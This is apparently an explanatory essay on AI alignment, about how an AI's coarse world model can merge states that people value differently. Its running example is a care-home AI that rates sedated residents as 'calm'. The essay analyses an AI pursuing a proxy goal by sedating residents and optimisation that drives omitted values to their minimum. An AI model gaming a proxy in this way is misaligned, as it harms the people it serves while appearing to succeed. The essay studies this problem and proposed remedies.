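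Suppose another care home has never used sedatives. Its AI aims to keep residents calm and also records meals, and in its records every calm resident eats lunch. The AI then tries medication, and some residents become calm but leave their food. Until then, "keep residents calm" and "keep residents calm and eating" described the goal equally well, but for these residents medication achieves only the first. The AI now has a reason to ask the staff which one they meant, even though it has no state for sedation.

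In the original home, by contrast, 20% of the calm residents were already sedated. If the AI's goal counted them as successes even when they left their food, the records already favour "keep residents calm", and nothing splinters when sedation becomes more common. Splintering can therefore reveal a merge if the hidden difference first appears after training and the AI records something that changes with it. Repeated ratings work better for differences that were in the data from the start.

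A change in the AI's own model can also cause splintering. Armstrong's example is a physicist's model of gases that at first tracks only pressure, volume, temperature and amount. When the model adds the volume that a gas's molecules occupy, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" divides into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. *reward splintering for ai design* considers an AI that creates and updates all its own features except the reward, which people assign. Such an AI could split a cell without any human noticing, so it would have to check for itself whether its reward still had a single natural extension.

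Many splits won't matter to anybody. If calm residents start to wear winter clothes, calm and summer clothes no longer go together, and a person has to say that this is harmless. Sometimes people won't know whether a split matters. The old idea of honour covered reputation, chastity and personal integrity, and someone who had always seen these together might not know which one they cared about.

### Merges that leave no sign

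Human ratings can reveal a merge only if the raters have access to something the AI's description leaves out. If the home asks nurses to rate residents from the AI's log, every resident in the cell has the same entry, "calm, in bed". Any disagreement must then come from differences between the nurses, because the log doesn't distinguish a contented resident from a sedated one. Repeated ratings would show no difference between residents, which could wrongly reassure the designers. An automated judge that reads only the log has the same limitation. Fang and colleagues generated their threshold labels with other reward models and language models, which is inexpensive but can't reveal a fact missing from the text. Nurses who visit in person can also miss a light dose of sedative, and if they all miss it, their ratings will agree.

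Rare differences are also easy to miss. If one calm resident in a thousand is in serious danger, a sample of 100 calm residents will include nobody in danger about 90% of the time, and even a sample of 1,000 will include nobody in danger 37% of the time.

If a distinction never varied in the data, the data contain no sign that it is missing. In the home that had never used sedatives, reliable nurses would give every calm resident a 10. Repeated ratings would match, so distributional preference learning would find no spread. If the AI recorded only posture and position, features that had always occurred together would still do so after it began to medicate people. The nurses' average rating of calm residents would then fall from 10 to −6 while the AI's description of them stayed the same. This mismatch would be a clear sign of a merge, but it would appear only after the AI had sedated some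 residents, and only if the nurses were still rating them.

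## Adding the distinction back

The most direct response to a merged cell is to split it, so that the AI's world model has separate states for contented and sedated residents. The staff's utility function can then give each state its proper value. But the AI can still choose medication if its probabilities are wrong, so the designers also have to find out how likely each action is to lead to each new state.

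### From a named distinction to a new choice

In the care home, the staff first define the distinction clearly enough for different nurses to apply it the same way. They might count a resident as sedated if a drug is keeping the resident quiet. They then need evidence that separates the two kinds of case, such as medication charts or visits from nurses who talk to the residents. The designers use this evidence to add a variable to the AI's model. This splits the two calm states into four, making six states in total, and the AI's model now refines the staff's.

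The designers still have to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each new state. They also have to define the utility function on the enlarged model, using the staff's values for content, sedated and agitated residents. The table shows what happens if they skip the estimates and assume that 80% of calm residents, the share in past records, are content after any action.

| Action | Expected utility with the old 80/20 split | Expected utility with each action's own split |
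|---|---|---|
| Family visits | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Medication | 5.6 | −5.8 |
| Nothing | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With the old split, medication scores 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−2) = 5.6 and beats family visits, but the AI chooses visits when it uses the new estimates.

A few checks would be enough to correct the mistake. Medication is better than visits only if more than 77% of the residents it calms are content. If the true figure is 20%, the chance of finding eight or more contented residents in a random sample of ten is less than 1 in 10,000. But the nurses have to sample only residents whom medication has calmed, because a sample of all calm residents would mostly reproduce the old 80%. Past records can also mislead if the staff gave sedatives mainly to the most distressed residents, who might have responded differently from the rest. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but it would require sedating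 residents to test whether sedation is bad for them.

These checks let the AI choose between actions even if its sensors can't detect which residents are sedated. The AI would also need evidence about an individual resident to notice that they are drowsy and need fewer tablets.

### Teaching a robot a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for people to teach a robot a distinction that its reward function lacks. In one example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers computed from the state, such as the distance from its hand to the table. None of its features measures distance from the laptop, so no choice of weights explains the push. The robot detects the poor fit and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

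The person does this with *feature traces*. They move the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. Each trace tells the robot that earlier positions have more of the feature than later ones. A neural network φ learns to give every state a value between 0 and 1 that fits these comparisons, using the formula

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

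The formula allows for some mistakes in the person's ordering. The method assumes that the feature's value is near 1 at the start of every trace and near 0 at the end, which puts different traces on the same scale. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, contains 741 pairs to compare, so a few traces provide a lot of training data. The robot then adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero and adjusts the weight to account for the original push.

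Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a physical arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third, which was distance from the laptop, the table or a person. They compared the method with a network that was given the known features and learned its reward from demonstrations of the whole task. Feature teaching produced a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more states, an average of 61 each. A trace isolates one feature, whereas a demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much it matters.

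Twelve people who were new to the method then taught the same three features in a simulator. Bobu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in quality between the novices' features and an expert's, but a study this small could easily miss one. When an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, the novices' features led to more accurate rewards than demonstrations an expert gave on the physical robot.

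However, the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Comfort is much closer to contentment than distance from a laptop is. When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers had to train each feature on one or the other. They therefore needed to know in advance which inputs were relevant.

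All the features in these experiments were functions of positions and orientations that the robot already recorded, so the information was missing only from the reward function. A care-home AI with recordings of residents' speech might learn to distinguish drowsy from alert residents if a nurse ordered the recordings from drowsy to alert, but with posture readings alone it could not learn the difference from any number of traces.

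A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches each feature separately, then teaches the reward that combines them.

### Inferring the distinction from behaviour

People may also reveal a distinction through what they do, without setting out to teach it. In the maze experiments by Rane and colleagues, described earlier, an observer inferred a person's reward function R together with T̃, the simplified picture of the world that the person used for planning:

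P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The observer considers every combination of R and T̃, and favours those that were plausible beforehand and make the behaviour likely. In the care home, staff might often stop to talk to some calm residents and walk past others. An observer that allowed for a concept of sedation could explain this pattern, while one that used only posture and position might attribute it to chance.

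Rane and colleagues also bound how much an observer can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the world. If future rewards are discounted by γ per step, the gap in long-run reward between the two kinds of observer is at most

γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and D is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the true transition probabilities and those in the person's picture. With γ = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the bound is 9 × R_max. If rewards can't be negative, the most anyone could collect is 10 × R_max, so even a small mismatch might cause a large loss of reward.

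Human participants made similar joint inferences, but not perfectly. When the demonstrator didn't know about the passages and preferred the goal that might require them, 70% of participants inferred the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three scenarios. Across the four scenarios, human judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one. Four data points are too few to estimate the size of this difference reliably.

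The main limitation is that the researchers gave the observer a short list of possible pictures of the world, and the method can only select a human distinction that the list already includes. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded list would clearly not be enough.

### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network that bases its output on concepts people have named. One part of the network takes the input and predicts each concept, such as whether a resident is drowsy, in pain or sedated. Another part computes the output from these predictions alone. Designers train the first part on examples labelled with the concepts. A nurse who spots a wrong prediction can correct it and see how the output changes.

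The usual objection is *leakage*. The network normally passes on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no, and the exact number can carry unrelated information. For example, the network might give sedated residents a 91% probability of sedation if they are in bed and 93% if they are in chairs. The part that predicts falls could learn to infer a resident's position from that probability, even though position isn't on the list of concepts. If a nurse then changes the probability to 100%, she makes the sedation value more accurate but removes the information about position, so the fall prediction may get worse.

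Leakage also harms the utility calculation, because the number no longer measures only how likely the resident is to be sedated. Designers can prevent this kind of leakage by passing on only a yes or no. But this discards uncertainty about the concept, and it reduces accuracy if the task depends on something the list omits. A bottleneck therefore works best when people already know all the relevant concepts, and they often do not when a value distinction is missing.

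*Constituting What Counts*, a proposal for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, divides the work differently. It uses two categories from DOLCE, a formal scheme for classifying what exists. *Endurants* persist through time, such as a person or a cup, and *perdurants* unfold over time, such as a fall or a conversation. Under the proposal, humans decide which endurants there are, and the machine infers the perdurants that involve them. The proposal gives humans this role because they are accountable and have a stake in the situation, a reason that would apply even if machines could choose the endurants themselves.

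This would help if an AI had no concept of a resident as one continuing person. It seems less suitable for the care home, because DOLCE classes temporary states as perdurants, so identifying sedation would be left to the machine. But the staff are accountable for whether residents are sedated as well as for who the residents are, so the argument from accountability seems to support giving people a say over states and events too.

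### What happens to the old probabilities

When designers divide a cell, they also have to decide what to do with the AI's existing probabilities. Decision theorists study this problem as *growing awareness*, in which an agent begins to consider possibilities that its model left out. The standard Bayesian rule for learning doesn't cover it, because that rule only revises probabilities for possibilities the agent has already considered.

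Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive a rule from axioms about how an agent's preferences should carry over to an enlarged model. Let s and t be two old states with positive probability, and let E(s) and E(t) be the sets of new states into which they divide. Then

P_new(E(s)) / P_new(E(t)) = P_old(s) / P_old(t)

The old states keep their relative probabilities. If the new states only divide the old ones, each old state also keeps its total probability, because the probabilities must still add up to one. If a new possibility lies outside all the old states, each old state loses probability to it in proportion to what it had. The name comes from the fact that an agent who later ruled out this possibility would return to the old probabilities by ordinary Bayesian updating.

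For example, the care-home AI predicts that after family visits a resident has a 70% chance of being calm and a 30% chance of being agitated. When the designers split the calm state into content and sedated, the probabilities of those two states must add up to 70%. If they then add a 10% chance that the resident is out with relatives, calm falls to 63% and agitated to 27%, which keeps their ratio at 7 to 3.

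The rule doesn't determine how the calm state's 70% divides between content and sedated. Depending on the division, the expected utility of family visits could range from −7.6 to 6.4, and that of medication from −9.6 to 9.4, so the AI can't use the rule to choose between them. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probabilities of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply an agent's initial probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the designers still need evidence about the split.

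*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that the remaining probabilities can be settled by further assuming that the outcomes of different actions are statistically independent. When someone discovers a new action and learns how likely each of its outcomes is, they can then multiply these figures by the old probabilities. The paper points out that the assumption often fails. For instance, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. A similar shortcut in the care home would be to assume that sedation is independent of the action taken and apply the old 20% to every action, which is the mistake that made medication look best.

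### Counterexamples to the ratio rule

Some philosophers have extended the rule from mutually exclusive states to propositions in general. Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that this version fails. In her first example, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give Bob and the landlord a 50% probability each of being the singer. You know of no other tenants, so you also give a 50% probability to the singer being a tenant. Then you realize there may be another tenant. To preserve both the ratio of landlord to Bob and the ratio of landlord to tenant, you would have to give the other tenant zero probability of being the singer.

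It seems natural here to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, perhaps at 40% each, with 20% for the other tenant. But Mahtani's second example has the same structure and needs a different answer. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you think that the tails side always shows a lion, but then you realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If you kept heads and the lion equally likely, you might give 40% to each and 20% to Stonehenge, which would give a fair coin a 60% chance of landing tails. Heads and tails should stay equally likely, and the lion should become less likely.

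Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction on the rule can handle both cases. In her view, the right response depends on attitudes you already had towards the possibility, even if you had never consciously considered it.

If the care home's designers previously treated "calm" and "content" as equivalent, they must likewise choose which one keeps the 70% figure. The posture sensors measured calmness, so "calm" should keep it and the figure for "content" should fall, as the lion's does in the coin example. The designers can work this out only because they know where the 70% came from.

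Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, also deny that the rule is a general requirement of rationality. In their example, someone is wondering whether tonight's film will be in French or German, and then realises that the difficulty of the language matters too. If the person thought German twice as likely as French, the rule requires keeping that ratio. But if the person also knows that the cinema prefers films in simple language, and that most of those are French, thinking about difficulty is a reason to consider French more likely than before.

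Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness replaces the whole space of possibilities and can change how an agent understands the old ones, so there is no clear boundary between beliefs that should change and beliefs that should stay fixed. They accept that the rule is arguably sound within the restricted models for which its defenders proposed it, such as Karni and Vierø's.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that becoming aware of a possibility can also be evidence. If the designers first think of sedation because a worried nurse reports several drowsy residents, they learn that it is possible and also something about how common it is. If they kept all the old probability ratios, they would be ignoring the report.

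Roussos and de Canson have replied to these objections. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos divides the process into revising the possibilities and then extending beliefs to them. He argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first step before anyone can state a rule for the second. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends ordinary Bayesianism and argues that awareness always grows by drawing finer distinctions. Both views fit the care home well, since its designers are dividing an existing state and have to be clear about what that state originally meant. On either view, they still need to measure how many calm residents are sedated after each action.

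### The cost of more variables

The most obvious difficulty in adding a distinction back is obtaining labels and sensors. A nurse can check ten residents in an afternoon, but rare conditions require far larger samples. An AI that responds to individual residents also needs continuing access to charts, speech or other evidence. Collecting this evidence intrudes on residents' privacy.

The number of possible states can also grow too quickly for any care home to label examples of them all. With k yes-or-no distinctions, there are 2^k combinations, which is 1,024 for ten distinctions and 1,048,576 for twenty.

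Designers can avoid listing the combinations by using a *factored* model, which stores a separate rule for each variable. If there are twenty yes-or-no variables, each with at most three yes-or-no direct causes, then each variable needs at most eight probabilities, one for each combination of its causes' values, and the whole model needs at most 160. This is a good reply if the variables do have few direct causes, though computing the effects of an action can still be slow.

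The utility function may be harder to simplify. Sedation is bad on an ordinary afternoon but welcome during a painful procedure, so the staff can't give it one fixed score and add that to the scores for everything else. They have to judge some combinations as a whole, and they may not know in advance which ones.

Later training can also remove the new variable. A network retrained only to predict falls would gain very little by keeping contented and sedated residents apart, as the earlier example showed. To protect the distinction, designers can keep sedation labels in the training objective, so that confusing the two groups raises the network's training loss. They can also test the network on labelled residents after each update. Both measures need fresh labels when conditions change, for example when the home starts using a sedative that produces different signs.

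### Cases unlike the labelled ones

A variable that works well on familiar cases may still fail on new ones. For example, a new implant might make residents cheerful, alert and talkative but unable to grieve. An AI trained to separate contented residents from sedated ones would probably classify them as content. The staff might disagree, or might never have thought about whether such residents are content.

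One argument holds that no automatic method could extend a human concept safely to all such cases from a finite set of examples. It considers *automated ontology identification*, a method that uses human answers to a yes-or-no question about easy cases to build a reporter for a trained predictor, like the one proposed for the SmartVault. The method comes with two guarantees:

- It never answers yes when the correct answer is no.
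- It answers yes, and therefore correctly, in at least one case outside the easy set.

Designers could add these newly answered cases to the easy set and run the method again. If they could always find a suitable predictor for the larger set, they could repeat this until they had covered every case. A finite number of answers about ordinary residents would then be enough to determine whether people with the implant are content. But people would answer that question partly by thinking about what they value, and the original answers contained no information about that. According to the argument, this is a reason to doubt that any such method exists.

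This argument doesn't prove impossibility, because the process could go on forever in smaller and smaller steps without reaching the difficult cases. The assumption that a suitable predictor always exists is also very strong, since the predictor would need a source of information for each new case. The easy answers might also reveal more about people's values than the argument allows.

Suppose two possible concepts of contentment agree on every labelled resident but disagree about residents with the implant. If nothing rules out either concept, a method that must never wrongly answer yes cannot answer yes for these residents. It can safely go beyond the labelled examples only if it has another reason to exclude one of the concepts, such as a justified assumption that human concepts follow natural boundaries. That assumption is more plausible for temperature than for contentment.

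Ordinary machine learning avoids this limit by accepting some errors. This is often reasonable, but errors can accumulate if designers use a model's answers as labels for the next round. If each round has an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is only 37%.

However, an AI may not need to classify every case. It could choose family visits, whose results the staff understand, and not use the implant. But to do this, it would have to recognise which new situations need a fresh human judgement, and that already requires some knowledge of what people value.

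## Keeping uncertainty over how the merged states split

Designers can't always add a missing distinction back. The care home may have no sensor that detects sedation and no staff to spare for labelling. The designers can then leave the calm cells merged and give the AI probabilities for what those cells contain. The AI still can't tell which residents are sedated, but it can allow for the chance that any given resident is.

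### Averaging over the hidden cases

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a rule for valuing a description that covers several cases. Its value is the average of the cases' values, weighted by how probable each case is if the description is true. If A and B can't both be true,

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

With the 80/20 split in the home's records, the value of "calm" is the cell average of 6, as before.

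Jeffrey's rule lets an AI use cells that fail the factorisation test, provided the weights fit the action. After medication, for example, calm is worth −6. The rule doesn't supply the weights, and an AI without a state for sedation can't work them out from its own model.

### A translation fitted to predictions

De Blanc tried to derive the weights from the structure of the two models. His agent starts with an old model, on which its programmers have defined a utility function, and then adopts a new, more accurate one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, a table for each action that gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another table that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

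De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. Both maps are *stochastic*, meaning they send each state to a probability distribution over the other model's states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ sends it to, which is the same kind of average that Jeffrey's rule uses.

A good pair of maps should let each model simulate the other, which is an approximate form of bisimulation. To simulate an action in the new model, one translates a new state into old states, applies the old model's transition table and translates the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The models should also agree about sensor readings after translation. De Blanc measures mismatch with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(P‖Q), which is zero if Q equals P and becomes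 large if Q gives a low probability to something likely under P. If T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new transition tables for action x, and A₀ and A₁ are the sensor tables, the maps should minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each of them, apparently by mistake.

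In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for maps by starting from random ones and making small improvements, and he kept the best result of ten runs. These maps matched the ends of the two corridors and sent the new middle square to the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal gave the right-hand square a utility of 1 and the others 0, as hoped.

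That agent moves to a model with more states. For a merge, the direction is reversed, so suppose that a person's model has five squares and the AI's has four. De Blanc's fitted φ⁻¹ then shows how each of the AI's squares splits among the person's five:

| Person's square | AI's square 1 | AI's square 2 | AI's square 3 | AI's square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
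| 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the person wants the AI to stand at the right end, the AI's four squares get utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1, which fully preserves the goal. If the person wants it to stand in the middle, the utilities are 0, 0.270, 0.283 and 0, so the AI can only aim for a square that has a fair chance of being the middle one.

It would choose its third square, but only by accident. Both corridors look the same in a mirror, so the mirror image of these maps has exactly the same score and would give 0.283 to the second square and 0.270 to the third. This does no harm here because the two squares are equally good guesses. But translating the middle square into the four-square model and back gives the middle square only 27.6% of the time, and each of its neighbours about 36% of the time.

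De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He hoped mainly to draw other researchers to the problem.

### Why accurate prediction doesn't fix the split

The main difficulty, which a better search wouldn't solve, is that no amount of sensor data can show how the merged states split. Suppose that contented and sedated residents produce the same sensor readings, and that all residents stay as they are whatever the staff do. Let p be the share of the calm cell that the map assigns to "content". Every value of p gives the same predictions about everything the AI observes.

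De Blanc's criterion still produces an answer, because it also compares predictions about the hidden states. A contented resident is certain to remain content. If someone translates that resident's state into the AI's model and back, the probability of "content" is only p. Likewise, the probability that a sedated resident remains sedated falls from 1 to 1 − p. The mismatch for each action is therefore

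−log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is one half. The answer would be one half whether 1% or 99% of calm residents were sedated, because the criterion counts each state once, however many residents are in it. The calm cell would get a value of 0, although its average in the records is 6.

De Blanc also requires the maps to depend only on the models' structure, not on how people label the states. If two states are structurally interchangeable, swapping them changes nothing the method can measure, so it has no basis for weighting the good state differently from the terrible one.

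If merged states lead to different outcomes, those outcomes give some evidence of how the states split. In an earlier example, contented residents fell on 4% of days and sedated ones on 6%. About 80% of the calm residents in the records were content, so calm residents fell on 4.4% of days. If only 20% of the residents calmed by medication were content, they would fall on 5.6% of days. An AI that knew the rates for contented and sedated residents could therefore estimate the split from how often calm residents fell. But it would need well over 1,000 days of residents' records to tell 5.6% from 4.4% reliably, and the estimate would be wrong if the drug changed the risk of falling in some other way. Someone would also need to have measured the two rates, which requires telling contented residents from sedated ones at least once.

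### When a fixed average is safe

Suppose the designers measure each cell's average utility once and use it to score every action. Let m(c) be the average they measured for cell c, and let mₐ(c) be the true average in that cell after action a. The action's true expected utility differs from its score by

Σ_c P(c | do(a)) × [mₐ(c) − m(c)]

If mₐ(c) equals m(c) for every action and every cell the action can lead to, this error is zero and the AI ranks all actions correctly. The split within a cell can change as long as the average stays the same. For example, a cell in which half the residents are content at 10 and half are bored at 2 also has an average of 6.

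The condition holds if actions affect the hidden difference only by moving residents between cells. Helping calm residents out of bed and into chairs, for example, probably leaves the same proportion of them sedated. If the condition fails but no cell's average changes by more than ε, each action's score is wrong by at most ε, and the highest-scoring action is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

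Medication violates the condition badly:

| Action | Score with calm fixed at 6 | Error | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family visits | 3.6 | 0.70 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Medication | 5.6 | 0.95 × (−6 − 6) = −11.4 | −5.8 |
| Nothing | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The AI chooses medication and gets −5.8 where it could have had 5.0, a loss of 10.8 points per resident.

### Treating the lost detail as random

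The obvious repair is to let the split depend on what caused the coarse state. The projected abstractions of Xia and Bareinboim do this within a causal model. In the earlier insurance example, where claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% under the other, their method divides a customer's plan into an observed part, "cheap" or "expensive", and an unobserved part, which says which cheap plan it is. The unobserved part becomes random noise in the rule for whether a claim succeeds. Giving someone a cheap plan then means drawing one of the two plans at random, and the probability of a successful claim is

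α × 0.9 + (1 − α) × 0.1

where α is the probability of drawing the better plan. This has the same form as Jeffrey's average.

Xia and Bareinboim consider several ways to choose α:

- Always taking the lowest or the highest possible success rate gives a definite answer, but they doubt that an analyst who asks about cheap plans means either extreme.
- Using the plan that the customer would otherwise have had seems natural, but analysts usually can't observe it, and it gives no answer for customers who would have bought the expensive plan.
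- Setting α to 0.5 ignores how common the two plans are.
- Using each plan's share of the whole market ignores who is selling it.

They settle on each plan's share given the direct causes of the customer's plan. Here that cause is the insurer, so α is 0.8 for one company and 0.2 for the other, which gives the success rates of 74% and 26% from earlier. If the companies were equally large, using the market-wide share would give a predicted rate of 50% for both.

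They prove that a coarse model built in this way agrees with the detailed model on every causal question that can be stated in coarse terms, as long as a coarse intervention means a random draw of this kind. However, the coarse model's causal diagram needs an extra arrow from the insurer directly to claims. The insurer affects claims only through the plan in the detailed model, but once the plan is hidden, the insurer carries information about it.

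Xia and Bareinboim tested the extra arrow on images of coloured digits, which they reduced to "light" or "dark". A neural network without the arrow failed to learn the right answer no matter how many images it had. A network with the arrow improved with more data, and made smaller errors than one that used the full images.

In the care home, the staff's action directly affects whether a resident is calm. The method would therefore assume that 90% of calm residents are content after visits and 20% after medication, and it would draw an arrow directly from the action to utility. The AI would then rank the actions correctly. But these percentages have to come from records of which residents were content and which were sedated, and no such records exist for an action nobody has tried.

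### Specifying how an intervention happens

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) requires anyone who replaces a detailed model with a coarse one to supply a rule for measuring the coarse variables and an *intervention kernel*. For each coarse intervention, the kernel gives the probability of every detailed way of carrying it out.

Their example of an ambiguous intervention is setting a room thermometer to a given reading. Someone could do this by holding a lighter next to it or taping down the needle, and a model that represents the intervention only as "set the reading" doesn't distinguish the two. They also discuss total cholesterol, which merges HDL and LDL. If doctors change the total only by prescribing a few diets with similar effects on the two types, the coarse model's error is low. If they can prescribe any diet, the error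 may be much higher.

"Make the resident calm" is ambiguous in the same way. If the kernel contains only family visits, a single split of 90 to 10 is accurate. If it mixes visits with medication, the split is wrong for both. A kernel can therefore record which actions a split is valid for, and designers could stop the AI from using any other actions.

Rischel and Weichwald measure a coarse model's error by comparing its predicted distribution with the one produced by drawing a detailed intervention from the kernel, running the detailed model and translating the outcome into coarse terms. The error is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions over all interventions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. When someone simplifies a model in stages, the total error is at most the sum of the stages' errors. In their example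 of a room with two air conditioners, stages with errors of 0.2 and 0.22 gave a total of 0.37. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the total can exceed the sum. In the same example, stages of 0.22 and 0.39 gave a total of 1.52.

But this distance is a poor measure of lost value. Suppose a coarse model predicts no disasters, while the detailed model predicts a disaster in one case in 1,000. The distance is about 0.02 whether a disaster means a loss of ten points or a million. Rischel and Weichwald deliberately left out the importance of outcomes because modellers may not know what a model is for. If they do know, Rischel and Weichwald recommend judging the model by the actions it leads to. In the care home, that would require knowing the staff's utilities.

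### Omitted values under heavy optimisation

A split can be accurate when people measure it but become wrong as an AI gets better at pursuing its goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an AI whose goal leaves out some of what a person values. In the paper's model, a state of the world has L attributes. The person wants more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from rising indefinitely. The person gives the AI a *proxy*, a utility function that increases with some attributes and ignores at least one. The AI then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

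If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the AI could reduce it further and spend the freed resources on the proxy.

This isn't always bad for the person, since what the AI gains might be worth the loss. The main theorem assumes that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If some omitted attribute can also fall far enough, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Without the closed and bounded condition, this is not guaranteed, because some proxy lets the AI succeed completely while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

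Diminishing returns alone can satisfy the condition. Suppose that calm x and contentment y have open-ended scales, that x + y can't exceed 10, and that the person's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). Utility is highest, at about −0.01, when x = y = 5. An AI that maximises x alone will drive y to its minimum. Utility falls to −1 if that minimum is 0, to −148 if it is −5, and to about −22,000 if it is −10.

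Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a system that recommends online content. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, eventually dropping below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy contains. Good early results from a proxy are therefore weak evidence that it will remain safe.

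An AI that scores every calm resident at 6 has a proxy that omits contentment. The more actions it can consider, the more likely it is to find one that produces calm but reduces contentment. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to the care home, because the staff's utilities can't fall below −10, which limits the loss. The theorem also assumes the AI optimizes its proxy as far as possible, which many real systems don't do.

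A proxy can cause trouble even if it omits little. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy slightly rewards a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an unrewarding state, so an agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at the intermediate step permanently.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. One is to make the AI keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. It is even harder after a merge, because an AI with no state for sedation can't check that the number of sedated residents stays the same.

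Their other remedy is to have the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, since the AI might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain before the next revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for the proxy. The person can then improve outcomes steadily by always including in the proxy the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource, as long as the AI changes the world slowly enough between revisions.

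If the AI also holds the omitted attributes fixed, and the person keeps choosing the most and least valuable attributes to trade against each other, the process converges on the best possible state. But every version with revisions requires the person to see the true state of the world, including whether residents are sedated.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting an AI's optimisation power. In the care home, an AI that chose at random between its two highest-scoring actions would achieve −0.4 on average, compared with −5.8 if it always chose the top one. Random choice protects against wrong scores but gives up part of the benefit when the scores are right.

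### Probabilities over possible splits

If nobody has measured how a cell splits after an action, the AI can hold a probability distribution over the possible splits. Among the residents whom an action calms, let q be the share who are content. In the care home, the expected utility is 14q − 7.6 for visits and 19q − 9.6 for medication.

Both formulas are linear in q, so only the average value of q matters. An AI that considers every split possible, but expects 80% on average, makes the same choice as one that is certain of 80%. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make an AI that maximises expected utility more careful. To be more careful, it has to expect a different split after medication than after visits.

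Designers who know nothing about the splits might treat every possible share of content residents among the calm, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5 for each action. Visits then score −0.6 and medication scores −0.1, so the AI medicates. The even spread favours whichever action calms the most people, even though it looks neutral, because it gives calm an average value of 0 and agitation a value of −2. The average also depends on how the designers list the possibilities. If they included calm residents who are too ill to complain and treated all three kinds alike, the average share of content residents would be one third.

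A distribution is useful because evidence can change it. Suppose nurses check ten residents calmed by medication and find that two are content. An AI that started with an even spread would lower its average for q from 0.5 to 3/12, or 0.25, and medication's score would fall to −4.85. Suppose another AI had treated the home's 80/20 records as equivalent to 100 observations of medicated residents. Its average would fall only from 0.80 to 0.75, and medication would still score about 4.6, ahead of visits at 3.6. This AI does worse than the first because its initial confidence came from data about the wrong residents.

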